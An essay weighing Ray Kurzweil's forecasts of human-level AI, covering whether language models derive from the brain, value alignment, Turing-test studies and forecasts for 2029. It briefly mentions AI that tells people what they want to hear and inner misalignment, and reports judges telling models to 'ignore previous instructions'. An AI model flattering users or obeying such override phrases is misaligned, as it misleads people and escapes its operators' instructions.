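The less friendly reviewers complained about other things. Kean, in *We Are the Borg*, objected to the "unrelenting insistence" that the Singularity is close. In the Spectator, Honigmann found some of the commentary on language models "almost quaint", because so much about them had appeared before the book came out. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* says Kurzweil's tone and expectations have hardly changed in twenty years. That is fair about his main dates and his optimism, but his account of how the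 machines would come about has changed a great deal.

### What else was the brain supposed to provide?

People hoped that reverse-engineering the brain would not only lead to AI whose workings they understood, but also teach them how their own minds work and help them treat brain disease.

Language models do little to fulfill the hope that AI research would help people understand themselves. A program that writes convincingly about grief, for example, does not show how a brain produces grief. Neuroscientists are still working on such questions, but people can now build very capable machines without waiting for the answers.

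The medical hopes may have been set back less. Kurzweil writes in 2024 that neural networks have begun to produce major medical discoveries by simulating biology. A drug for a brain disease can work before anyone fully understands the brain, so AI might help patients in ways that have little to do with reverse-engineering it. But the designers of devices such as Berger's memory chip have to know what signals the damaged region would have sent.

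The clearest loss in the 2024 account is an understanding of how the machines work. In 2005 Kurzweil expected researchers to understand the algorithms of a brain region, then refine and extend them, before building anything. In 2024 he says an advantage of the connectionist approach is that it "allows you to solve problems without understanding ...". He adds that such a system can become a "black box" that gives the right answer but can't explain how it found it. This worries him in medicine and law enforcement, where people will want to see the reasoning behind a decision. Researchers are trying to make neural networks more transparent, and he writes that it "remains to be seen" how well this will work as the networks grow.

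His new position is also a better answer to the complexity brake. His earlier case against Allen and Greaves depended on the brain's design being simple enough to understand. By 2024 he could have replied that engineers can leave the complexity to the training process, though this would give up the understanding that made the brain route attractive.

It is uncertain how much understanding the brain route would have provided. The machines Kurzweil described in 2005 would also have had to learn, by methods whose results are "not fully predictable". What they learned would have been spread across many connections rather than stored in particular ones. He made a similar point in 2012 about Watson, the IBM computer that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He wrote that even someone who perfectly understood all of Watson's components could not predict its reaction to a given situation,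 and that a person would need centuries to thoroughly analyze a single three-second query.

Successfully reverse-engineering the brain would at least have given engineers a list of regions and their functions, a useful place to start when a machine makes a bad decision. A neural network comes with no such list, so researchers have to look for meaningful parts after training. They have a big advantage over neuroscientists because they can read and change any number in the network. But Jonas and Kording had that kind of access to their chip, and it did not show them what to look for.

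In *The Promise and Peril of AI* (2024), an essay adapted from the 2024 book, Kurzweil argues that people won't be able to fully understand most decisions of a superintelligent AI, even if it explains them. For example, if a program far better than any human at the board game Go explained its strategy, the best player in the world would not entirely follow. This limit doesn't depend on the route, so a machine built on the brain's principles would pose the same problem once it was much cleverer than people.

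### Would the machines share human values?

In chapter 8 of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil called intelligence "inherently impossible to control" and accepted that there would be no absolute protection against advanced AI. He put his hopes in the market and in the merger of people with machines. Customers would have to accept each small step in AI, he argued, which would encourage developers to build in widely shared values. He also wrote that AI "will reflect our values because it will be us", since it would become part of people's bodies and brains. He did not argue that a machine would have human values because it was modelled on the human brain.

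Kurzweil makes almost the same argument in the 2024 essay, but he no longer mentions bodies and brains at this point in it. He argues that AI will reflect human values because it comes out of "a deeply integrated economic infrastructure", and so "in an important sense" it will be us.

The change matters because, by Kurzweil's 2024 dates, machines could match people for several years without literally being part of anyone. In 2005 he expected people to have software in their brains in the 2020s, so the merger would have begun by the time human-level AI arrived. In 2024 he expects human-level AI by 2029 and the connection to the brain in the 2030s. In the years between, the argument has to rest on the market and other institutions.

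The market offers only weak support. Bill Hibbard's *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* points out that people differ, so it matters whose values the AI reflects. Customers choose products that suit them, and those products can harm people who had no say in the purchase. Hibbard preferred regulation, backed by AIs that comply with the rules and help find and eliminate those that don't. The New Republic complains that Kurzweil shows little suspicion of the motives of governments and companies. Even the Cato reviewer, who shares Kurzweil's preference for light regulation, worries that it may be naive.

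Kurzweil's own essay contains a strong counterexample in military powers, which don't need customers to accept their weapons. He writes that they will have strong incentives to race for superintelligent AI, and that a race makes them more likely to neglect safety.

According to the Cato Institute review, the 2024 book's chapter on dangers covers deliberate misuse and two kinds of accident. In "outer misalignment", the programmers mean well but give the AI instructions that lead to harm. In "inner misalignment", the AI learns ways of reaching its goal that produce bad behaviour. Inner misalignment is especially relevant to the new route, because the training process finds those methods and nobody has to understand them first. Besides relying on the market, Kurzweil supports the Asilomar principles, guidelines for safe AI from a 2017 conference he attended, and takes an interest in research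 on getting an AI to report all the relevant information it has instead of what it predicts people want to hear.

Someone who prefers the new route could reply that language models learn human values from human writing, including laws, novels, apologies and arguments about right and wrong. A reverse-engineered brain would have needed a moral education too, since a newborn has no moral code.

Kurzweil's 2012 theory partly supports this reply. In *How to Make a Mind*, he wrote that human goals begin with centres for pleasure and fear in the "old brain", the parts that evolved before the neocortex. A digital neocortex would not have those centres, so its builders would have to give it a purpose. Even a perfect copy of the neocortex's methods would therefore not bring human motives with it. He thought people would have to consider the "moral education" of such machines and suggested starting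 with the golden rule.

Human writing probably gives a language model more information about what people value than any brain scan could. But a model can have that information without acting on those values. To predict text well, it has to be able to continue a swindler's letter as well as a judge's ruling, and its behaviour then depends heavily on how developers train it afterwards. An AI that tells people what they want to hear, for example, may have a very accurate picture of them. Even a model that reliably acted on the values in its training text would need some way to choose among them. Kurzweil suggested giving a digital brain the goal of contributing to a better world, then immediately asked "Better for whom?" People have written many conflicting answers to that question.

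## Are language models reverse-engineered brains?

Nobody built a language model from brain scans. But language models are neural networks, and neural networks began as a simplified picture of nerve cells, so someone could argue that Kurzweil's route succeeded in another form. The answer depends on how much a design has to owe to the brain. Three tests, from strictest to loosest, make the question easier to settle:

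- The data test: did measurements of real brains supply the design?
- The theory test: did an explanation of how brains work supply it?
- The inspiration test: did the brain suggest the general idea, while engineers worked out the design themselves?

In 2005 Kurzweil expected brain scans to yield a model of every brain region, so the designs he forecast would pass the data test, but none of the main parts of a language model do.

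| Part | Main source of the idea | Strictest test it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial neurons (1943) | A simplified account of how nerve cells fire | Theory |
| Backpropagation (1986) | Mathematics for reducing a network's errors | None |
| Attention (2014) and the transformer (2017) | Problems in machine translation | None |
| Training on text | The probability of a sentence | None |
| Reinforcement learning (1980s) | Engineering, with some help from studies of animal learning | Inspiration |

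### Artificial neurons

In the late 1930s, physiologists were developing the idea that a neuron adds up its inputs and then sends out a pulse. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a simplified version mathematically. Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, credits them, and later Rosenblatt, with showing that networks of such units could do logic and recognise patterns.

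Language models still use a version of this unit. In the original transformer, the design behind today's language models, some layers consist of units that add up their weighted inputs and pass on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Real neurons send pulses over time and are much more complicated, but these units clearly derive from a theory of the neuron. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* describes a second borrowed idea, the principle that a network stores information in the strengths of its connections.

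This kind of influence doesn't make something a reverse-engineered brain, though, because ordinary digital computers have it too. According to The Transmitter, John von Neumann's 1945 report on their architecture cited only one work, the McCulloch and Pitts paper.

### Backpropagation

Rosenblatt's single-layer networks could only adjust the connections leading directly to the output. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) showed how to train the layers between input and output, and stressed that this lets a network create useful new features. None of the four works they cite is an experiment on living neurons. Backpropagation is a calculation about a mathematical function and does not depend on how brains work.

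In 2005 Kurzweil called backpropagation "not a feasible model" of how real brains learn, because they lack the backward connections it requires, though he granted that it was useful for pattern recognition in computers. The textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* now describes this same method as the one behind language models and essentially every other powerful neural network, and says that "nothing else even comes close".

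He may have ruled it out too quickly. The cortex has plenty of feedback connections, but it is harder to say whether they could carry the right signals. Backpropagation sends errors back through the same connection strengths that carried the activity forward. A synapse works in one direction, so a brain would need a second set of connections whose strengths stayed matched to the first. *Local processors* (2026) gives this need for symmetrical pathways as one reason researchers consider the method biologically implausible. Quanta Magazine (2021) called real brains "highly unlikely" to use the same algorithm and described three alternatives that might achieve something similar.

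Researchers have since come closer to a version that a brain could run. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, simulated a cortex with two groups of neurons in each area. One group represents what the network is processing, and the other carries errors. Both work continuously, whereas an ordinary artificial network alternates between a forward and a backward pass. The team based the connections between areas on measurements of the macaque visual cortex. The simulation learned a range of tasks and kept working as they added areas.

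The team also point to real neurons, found in humans, monkeys, mice and birds, that respond when an animal's expectations fail. These responses make it reasonable to think the cortex uses errors to learn, but they also fit predictive coding, a related theory in which brain areas constantly try to predict each other's activity. Another model, in *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning*, calculates errors inside dendrites, the branches where a neuron receives its inputs. The experimental paper *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* states that how the brain determines which synapses to change "remains unknown".

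If the brain turns out to use something like backpropagation, Kurzweil's 2005 remark will have been wrong. That would not strengthen his case for reaching AI by reverse-engineering the brain, because engineers had the algorithm by 1986 and neuroscientists looked for it in the brain afterwards. Gershman thinks this is typical, and that ideas have mostly moved from AI to neuroscience.

### Attention and the transformer

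Of all the parts of a language model, attention sounds the most like psychology, but it began as a repair to translation software. Earlier translation networks squeezed a whole sentence into a list of numbers of fixed length, and a second network wrote the translation from that list. They did badly on long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the fixed length was the bottleneck, so their network keeps a separate list for each word of the original. Before it writes each new word, it does three things:

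1. It scores every word of the original for relevance.
2. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
3. It averages the lists using those weights.

In one example, the network translated "European Economic Area" into French, which puts the noun first. It skipped ahead to "Area" to write "zone", then worked backwards through the other two words. For networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the change raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8 on BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. Bahdanau and colleagues called the mechanism "attention" when explaining it intuitively, but they built it because of the bottleneck.

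Their network still read sentences one word after another, as recurrent networks do. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed that step and called the result the transformer. Each word in it produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The network compares a word's query with the keys of the other words, turns the results into weights, and uses them to average the values:

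Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for all the words. QKᵀ gives a score for every query paired with every key, and softmax turns the scores into weights. Dividing by √dₖ, where dₖ is the number of entries in each key, keeps the scores from becoming so large that they interfere with training.

Vaswani and colleagues justified this design by how much computation each layer needs, how much of it can happen at once, and how many steps a signal must take between distant words. A recurrent network needs a thousand steps in a row to read a thousand words, while a self-attention layer connects all of them in a constant number of steps. That suits graphics processors, which do many calculations at once. Their larger model trained in three and a half days on eight of these processors. None of the 40 works the paper cites is about neuroscience.

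A reference list can miss indirect influences. The Transmitter traces dropout, which switches off random units during training, to the unreliability of real synapses. The transformer used dropout, and one version scored 25.8 on a translation test with it and 24.6 without it. If The Transmitter is right about dropout's origin, the brain contributed something useful to the transformer, but the transformer would still have worked without dropout.

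The larger change in language models was a move away from brain-like designs. According to The Transmitter, brain-inspired recurrent networks seemed the most promising approach to language until 2017, and the transformers that replaced them are strikingly "un-brain-like". Their attention mechanism multiplies one pattern of activity by another, which would be hard for neurons to do. It also has little to do with what psychologists usually mean by attention, in which expectations or a conscious choice affect what a person notices.

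### Training on text

Bahdanau and colleagues also explain why a network should learn by predicting the next word. The probability of a sentence is the probability of its first word, times the probability of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on, so a network that makes each of these predictions well can also estimate how probable a whole sentence is. Their network predicted the next word of a translation, and a language model does the same without a source text to translate.

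The translation researchers justified their method with probability rather than a theory of the brain, and they trained on ordinary writing. Such a theory could have suggested the method, though. Hawkins argued in 2004 that the neocortex constantly predicts what comes next, and anyone who believed him might have tried training a machine to do the same.

### Reinforcement learning

After a language model has learned from text, developers often train it further by rewarding good answers. This method, called reinforcement learning, more plausibly comes from biology. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) describes it as directly inspired by research on animal learning and conditioning.

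Gershman examined the history and found a weaker link. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who developed much of the theory, were interested in both animals and machines. Their best-known algorithm, temporal-difference learning, keeps a running prediction of future reward and corrects it whenever a later prediction differs. Their major 1981 paper on animal conditioning and their 1990 account drew on largely the same experiments, but only the second used the algorithm. Gershman argues that if the animal data had been enough to suggest it, they would probably have found it by 1981. They first had to work out what problem a learning machine needs to solve. The best-known brain evidence, which concerns the chemical dopamine, came later still.

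Even where recordings of neurons clearly influenced a design, engineers departed from them. The best example is the convolutional network, long the leading design for recognising images. Kunihiko Fukushima based an early version, published in 1980, on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's recordings from the visual cortex. In his network, the units in a layer all detect the same pattern in different places. The cells Hubel and Wiesel recorded were much more varied. Some responded to an area of the visual field 4 degrees across, others to one of 10 degrees, and many responded to only one eye. Gershman points out that the unrealistic assumption of uniformity was very useful, because units that detect the same pattern can share their connection strengths, which leaves far fewer to learn.

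### Do language models resemble brains anyway?

Activity inside a language model can predict activity in the brain of a person hearing the same words. Raugel, d'Ascoli and Rapin (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, tested this with brain recordings from people listening to 10 hours of an audiobook. For each layer of a model, they fitted a linear formula connecting the layer's activity with the brain signals around the start of each word, and used correlation to measure how well the two matched. The first layers best matched early brain responses, and deeper layers best matched later ones. This order depended on the model's size and how much earlier text it could use.

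*What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026) reports a similar comparison for conversations. The middle layers of Meta's Llama 3.1 predicted brain activity best, both when people were speaking and when they were listening. The match improved when the model had more of the preceding conversation.

The meaning of this match is less clear. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports that models predicted brain activity in three languages, but that much the same brain areas matched whichever layer the researchers used. That is hard to explain if successive layers correspond to successive stages of the cortex. The researchers also could not explain the differences in match between layers by how surprising the words were or how much the layers compressed information. The models and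 the brain may match mainly because both represent what words mean. These results do not contradict Raugel and colleagues, who studied when the brain responded rather than where, but they are a reason for caution about claims that models and brains compute in the same way.

Even a perfect match between a language model and the brain would not show that engineers had taken the design from the brain. Octopuses and humans separately evolved eyes with a lens and a retina because that design is a good way to form an image. Language models and brains also have a problem in common, since both process the same words and the meaning of each word depends on the ones before it.

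Raugel and colleagues found support for this explanation when they saw the same order in recurrent networks as in transformers. The two have very different wiring, so the order probably comes from learning language, not from a feature that engineers copied. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) cites earlier work in which larger models matched the brain better, but only until they reached roughly human-level competence in language.

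Gershman argues that if engineers invent an algorithm and neuroscientists then find evidence of it in the brain, that is a good clue the engineers are on the right track towards human-like intelligence. But the algorithm has to come before the brain evidence, which is the opposite of the order Kurzweil forecast.

### The best case for Kurzweil

Kurzweil was right about the kind of system that would succeed. The "self-organizing" methods he favoured in 2005 included neural networks, and in his 2007 talk he called self-organisation the key to the cerebellum's "brilliant design". *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (2018), a summary of the 1986 backpropagation paper of the same name, describes the goal in nearly the same terms, as building "self-organising neural networks" whose internal structure suits the task. A language model fits that description far better than a hand-built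 system like Cyc. But by 2005 researchers already knew, without scanning brains, that machines could be trained. Sphinx II, for example, had learned to recognise speech from recordings in the early 1990s.

Kurzweil also had two examples that seem to pass the data test. One was his own speech recogniser, which was improved by findings about hearing that he called counterintuitive. The other came from Poggio, who told him that discoveries about the early visual cortex had greatly improved a computer simulation of vision, although Poggio's team had not understood why at first. The team apparently copied something useful before they could explain it, which partly answers Gershman's argument that nobody can tell which details of the brain to copy without already having a computational theory.

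These examples are still far from a design for a mind. In both, the engineers already had a working program and used biology to improve its early processing of sounds or images. A language model that takes text as input doesn't have that stage.

On the strong reading of Kurzweil's claim, the software for human-level AI has to come from reverse-engineering the brain. Nobody built the leading AI systems of 2026 that way. In 2024, Kurzweil himself credited AI's breakthroughs to "algorithmic innovations and the emergence of big data". It may still turn out that nobody reaches human-level AI by 2029 without the brain's principles. But unless brain research catches up very quickly, that would mean human-level AI had not arrived by his date.

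The weak reading, that the brain is the best of several sources of ideas, is easier to defend, but mostly for work done long before the forecast. The artificial neuron dates from 1943, and the studies of animal learning that interested Sutton and Barto were available by 1981. Kurzweil expected new brain data to speed up AI after 2005. But *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025), which argues that AI should borrow more from the brain, concedes that the flow of new ideas from neuroscience "has diminished in recent years" as developers turned to more computing power and data. For the language models in use in 2026, machine translation research was a better source of new ideas than brain research.

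## Is the 2029 date holding?

Whether the 2029 date is holding depends on the test. Kurzweil has variously predicted that by 2029 a machine will pass a Turing test, match the whole range of human abilities or, more recently, have expert skill in thousands of fields. Language models have passed an easy version of the Turing test, but no machine has met either of the broader standards in full.

| Standard | What a machine must do | Position in December 2026 |
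|---|---|---|
| Five-minute Turing test | Seem human to ordinary judges in a short text chat | Language models passed in 2025 |
| Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor | Seem human to three chosen judges in two-hour interviews | Open, with no known attempt under the full rules |
| Kurzweil's recent definition | Match experts in thousands of fields and combine their insights | Met in some fields at most |
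| Kurzweil's 2005 definition | Match people in everything, including movement and emotion | Not met, most obviously in physical skills |

### Can a machine seem human for five minutes?

The Loebner Prize was an annual competition in which programs tried to fool expert judges. According to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), it ended in 2020 without ever awarding its grand prize for a program that passed robustly. Language models soon did better against the general public. In a large online test, people chatted for two minutes with a person or a model, and the models passed about 40 percent of the time. But each turn lasted at most 20 seconds, so people couldn't ask very searching questions.

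Jones and Bergen (2025) report in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that judges in their 2024 experiment took GPT-4 for a human 54 percent of the time. The judges talked to one partner at a time, which is a fairly lenient format because they had no real person to compare the machine with.

Their 2025 study used the harder format that Turing first described. Each judge chatted with a person and a program at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, and then decided which was the person. The 284 participants were psychology students and paid online workers, and the results cover 1,023 games. A judge who guessed at random would pick the program as the person half the time.

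Some of the language models got a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human, along with background such as recent news. Others also got the persona of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who writes very short messages, uses some slang and doesn't know much about the world. The table shows how often judges picked the program as the human.

| Program | Students | Online workers | Overall |
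|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 did better than the real people it was competing against in both groups, a clear pass for this version of the test. But ELIZA's score is a reason for caution about the judges, some of whom chose it as the human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect from an AI.

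Jones and Bergen treat the test as a measure of how humanlike a machine is, not as a direct test of intelligence. Their transcripts support this, since judges made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs that a partner was human. Kurzweil similarly wrote in his 2024 book that a program would have to seem far less intelligent than it was in many areas, since one that could solve any maths problem instantly would give itself away. The instruction not to know much about the world made GPT-4.5 seem less knowledgeable than it was.

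Other researchers have questioned claims that a model has passed the Turing test. Kaber and Bartneck (2025) did so two months before Jones and Bergen released their results. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) cites ten experiments in which judges correctly identified ChatGPT-4 nine times, and argues for longer conversations, a quiz beforehand to screen out careless participants, and bonus payments to keep the rest interested. But ChatGPT-4 is older than GPT-4.5, so those experiments can't show whether better conditions would have let judges identify the newer model.

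People also disagree about whether language models have passed and what a pass would mean. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) distinguishes those who think the models have passed and therefore show signs of thinking, those who think they have passed without being intelligent, and those who think they have not passed. Whether they have passed matters most for Kurzweil's forecast, because he never accepted that a few minutes of chat would be enough.

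### The bet with Mitch Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Under the terms of *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the $20,000 stake goes to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins and to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor does. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

The rules, set out by Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, are much more demanding than a five-minute chat:

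1. Kurzweil and Kapor, or people who represent their views, choose a third committee member who takes a middle position. The committee then picks three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges do not know.
2. Each judge interviews the computer and all three foils by text, for two hours each. That makes eight hours for each judge and 24 hours in total.
3. Each judge decides whether each candidate is a human or a machine, and ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human).
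4. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. Its median rank must also be at least as high as the median rank of two of the foils.

A full session has at least three of these trials, or 72 hours of interviews. All the candidates, including the computer, may invent a life story.

Even a computer that the judges could not tell from the foils would often fail the ranking rule. If the judges ranked all four candidates at random and no two had the same median rank, only the top two would meet the condition, so the computer would fail half the time. Ties would improve its chances somewhat. The committee would also have to decide how to combine the results of several trials.

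Kurzweil can have more than one attempt. He can call for a session at any time if he raises the money, although the foundation can refuse to hold more than two before the final one in 2029. He wins if a computer passes before the end of that year.

One rule requires the judges and foils to be humans whose intelligence has not been enhanced by machine intelligence, and it explicitly covers the use of an external computer. The rule is obviously meant to stop a judge from asking one AI to identify another, or a foil from getting help with the answers. But by 2029 it may be hard to find a suitable judge who never uses AI, so the committee will have to interpret the rule generously.

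The rules of the bet allow any nonbiological system, however it works, including one that emulates neurons. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil argued for his side of the bet on the grounds that reverse-engineering the brain would lead to programs that can think like people. A language model could win him the bet even though that argument was wrong.

Nobody appears to have held a full session under these rules. In 2014 the organisers of another contest announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil declined to claim the bet money on that basis, according to Business Insider India's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014). He posted a transcript of his own conversation with the chatbot, which he found lacking, and predicted a long period of dubious claims before a real pass.

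In a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Kurzweil still wanted a hard test, one that lasted for hours and had a judge who knew what computers could and could not do. He thought even an average engineer might not be good enough as the judge. He expected the machine that passed in 2029 to be a large language model, though one that went beyond the models of the time.

The five-minute results do not settle whether a language model could pass now. Jones and Bergen found that judges did best when they wrote something strange to see how their partner would react, or tried tricks such as telling it to ignore its previous instructions. Few judges did either, but an expert with two hours would have time for both. However, people who knew more about language models were not consistently better at spotting them. GPT-4.5 is nearly two years old, and a newer model with a carefully written persona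 might do well. But a two-hour conversation offers many more chances to make a mistake, and nobody has shown that a model can avoid them all.

### What would count as human-level AI?

AI Impacts notes that in 2005 Kurzweil thought passing the Turing test would indicate "intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans". He still gave the test a lot of weight in 2024, when he wrote that an AI that passes a valid version has mastered language and commonsense reasoning as people have. He also expected any machine at that level to be far better than the best humans in most fields.

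Kurzweil now separates passing the Turing test from reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI). In a 2024 interview with Science Friday, he listed them as two things he had predicted for 2029, and described AGI as the point where "basically a computer can do anything a human can do". By early 2026 he had made his definition of AGI more specific but kept the 2029 date. Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown*, a summary of a podcast, reports that he no longer regards the Turing test as enough, because passing it only means matching an ordinary person, whereas he thinks AGI requires expertise in thousands of fields and the ability to combine insights from them.

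No human meets that definition. A machine could be better than any person at almost every intellectual task and still fall short because it was mediocre in a few hundred fields. In this respect Kurzweil has, to his credit, made his forecast harder to fulfil. But the new definition, as summarised, does not mention moving through the physical world or responding well to emotions, both of which he included in 2005, so a program without a body could satisfy it.

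Whether people think Kurzweil was right could depend on which definition they use. A machine in 2029 that has expert knowledge of medicine, law and engineering but cannot make a bed might meet the 2026 definition, but it would clearly fail the 2005 one.

### How far have language models come?

Mathematics is one clear measure of progress. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each achieved a gold-medal score by solving five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

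Very few adults could solve these olympiad problems. But the people who set them already knew the answers, and contestants get four and a half hours for each set of three. A research mathematician may spend years on a question without knowing whether it has an answer. The olympiad results show great skill at solving problems chosen by someone else, but they are weaker evidence of skill at choosing problems.

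Answers in mathematics are also unusually easy to check. Developers can train an AI system on problems with known answers and grade each attempt immediately. A doctor who chooses a treatment or a manager who hires someone may wait months to learn whether the decision was good, and may never know for certain. Success in mathematics does not guarantee equal skill in the many fields like these.

A broader measure would better match Kurzweil's recent definition. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index is useful for comparing models, but it has no threshold for human level. It also can't capture everything that matters in a job.

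### The three gaps Kurzweil named in 2024

Kurzweil's 2024 book also gives a more specific way to check his prediction. According to a review on JD Supra, a legal website, he named three weaknesses that kept language models from reaching human level and thought developers would overcome all of them by 2029.

The first was memory for context. Models could work with only a limited amount of text at once, so they forgot the beginning of a long exchange. This limit should no longer matter much for the bet with Kapor. Two people who each typed 40 words a minute without stopping would produce about 10,000 words in two hours, and by 2024 some models could take in many times that amount. But room for more text does not by itself enable a model to remember a colleague's habits and past mistakes over several years.

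The second weakness was common sense, by which he meant a reliable model of how the real world works. In the 2022 interview, he said a language model could work out that ten elephants have 40 legs but didn't seem to understand the same question about 11 elephants. Models that can solve olympiad problems have clearly improved on that.

Noticing that something is wrong and stopping to ask is a large part of what people mean by common sense, and a mathematics contest does not test it. *Project Vend* (2025) describes lapses in this kind of judgement by a Claude model that ran a small shop in the San Francisco office of its developer, Anthropic, for about a month. The model sold some goods at a loss, told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist, and said that it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Developers have released more capable models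 since then, so the shop is not a fair measure of the latest ones.

Kurzweil's third gap was social interaction, including humour and tone of voice, which written text does not convey well. The five-minute tests are good evidence that this gap has narrowed. In half of the games, judges asked about their partners' opinions, feelings, humour or experiences, and GPT-4.5 still won most of the time when it had a persona. But the tests used text, so they could not cover tone of voice, and they paired strangers. The students were better judges than the online workers, perhaps because they could ask about lunch spots on campus or the latest slang. A friend or colleague would have much more shared history to draw on.

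### Robots

Kurzweil's 2005 definition involves a body, but none of this evidence does. Moravec, the roboticist who had used the retina to estimate the brain's computing power, expected robots to acquire physical skills first and abstract reasoning last. In a 2000 talk at Stanford, transcribed on organism.earth as *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, he described four generations of robots. The first would run programs for simple chores, perhaps as soon as 2010. The second would learn from experience, and the third would rehearse its actions in a simulated world. Only the fourth could reason about things in general. He thought the process would take thirty or forty years.

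Progress has come in nearly the opposite order from the one Moravec expected. Programs reached a gold-medal score on olympiad mathematics in 2025, but robots have made no comparable progress with housework. Moravec correctly expected robot vacuum cleaners that map a house and return to a docking station, but the general-purpose household robot he expected to follow them did not appear by 2010.

This makes the physical part of the 2005 definition the part most likely to fail. A robot has to work in real time with objects that slip, break or turn up in unexpected places, and it can't practise millions of times in a real kitchen as easily as a program can practise mathematics. Three years is a short time to reach the ordinary human level in everything from cooking to plumbing. AI might speed up the design and training of robots, which makes the date uncertain but doesn't show that robots are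 close to that level.

### What did experts expect?

Kurzweil often contrasts his forecast with the views of experts. In the 2022 interview, he said his 1999 book had alarmed Stanford University so much that it held an international conference of AI experts that year to assess his date. He said the experts polled there expected, on average, that a machine would pass the Turing test in 100 years, and that a fifth of them thought it would never happen.

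The closest documented event is a symposium at Stanford on 1 April 2000. Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, organised it around the question "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?", which echoes the title of Kurzweil's book. An article of the same title in The Technium, by the writer Kevin Kelly, confirms that he and Kurzweil both took part.

The symposium does not sound much like the conference Kurzweil described. An announcement that Leitl (2000) forwarded to a mailing list describes a single Saturday afternoon event, free and open to the public. The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), a long report by an audience member, describes nine speakers and 700 to 800 listeners but mentions no poll. Hofstadter told the audience that he had deliberately chosen speakers who were open to the idea of machine minds. Moravec said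 in his talk that the speakers had all been discussing a time scale of about thirty or forty years.

Kurzweil may have had another meeting in mind, or may have remembered the "2100" in the title as a prediction. Without a record of the poll, his story is weak evidence of what experts believed in 1999. Moravec did tell the audience in his talk that Kurzweil's favourite way of reaching machine intelligence was to reverse-engineer the brain.

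Kurzweil has better evidence for a later period. In the 2024 book he cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts' combined forecast for human-level machine intelligence was around 2060. So even if the Stanford story is wrong, his date was about three decades earlier than experts expected only a few years before ChatGPT.

### What do forecasters expect now?

Kurzweil also wrote in 2024 that the consensus on Metaculus, a forecasting website, had "exactly agreed" with his 2029 date by May 2022, and had since been as early as 2026. Metaculus has several questions about advanced AI, with different standards, and it is hard to identify which one he meant. In the 2022 interview he said the earlier forecast, which had stood at 2042, was "for the Turing test". If the 2029 figure came from the same question, it was not a forecast of human-level AI in his broader sense. He also called the forecasters "AI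 experts", but anyone can sign up and make predictions.

One Metaculus question does match the bet with Kapor. In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Barnett (2020) asked whether a computer would pass the Turing test under the bet's rules before 2030. In October 2025, the forecast from 525 people was 85 percent. In July 2025, traders on another site, Manifold, gave Kurzweil a 60 percent chance in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*

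Both figures are more than a year old, so neither reflects the progress made in 2026. They also include practical risks that have little to do with AI. The foundation has to organise the test, the committee has to agree on the details, and somebody has to supply a machine that will pretend to be human for many hours.

A related Metaculus question concerned when a machine would first pass a long, informed and adversarial Turing test, in which knowledgeable judges try hard to expose it. In October 2025 the median forecast was 10 May 2029, less than eight months before Kurzweil's deadline, but the forecast range was wide, from November 2026 to October 2033.

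Forecasters were much more doubtful that a machine, acting on its own, could turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. In October 2025, Metaculus gave AI a 13 percent chance of doing this before 2030. Few people could do it either, so a failure would not show that a machine was below human level.

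## Can a forecast be right about the date and wrong about the route?

Someone can correctly predict that a friend will arrive at six and be wrong that she will come by train. Kurzweil's forecast may likewise be right about the date and wrong about the route. Some versions of human-level AI still look possible by 2029, but engineers have got this far without the brain models he expected.

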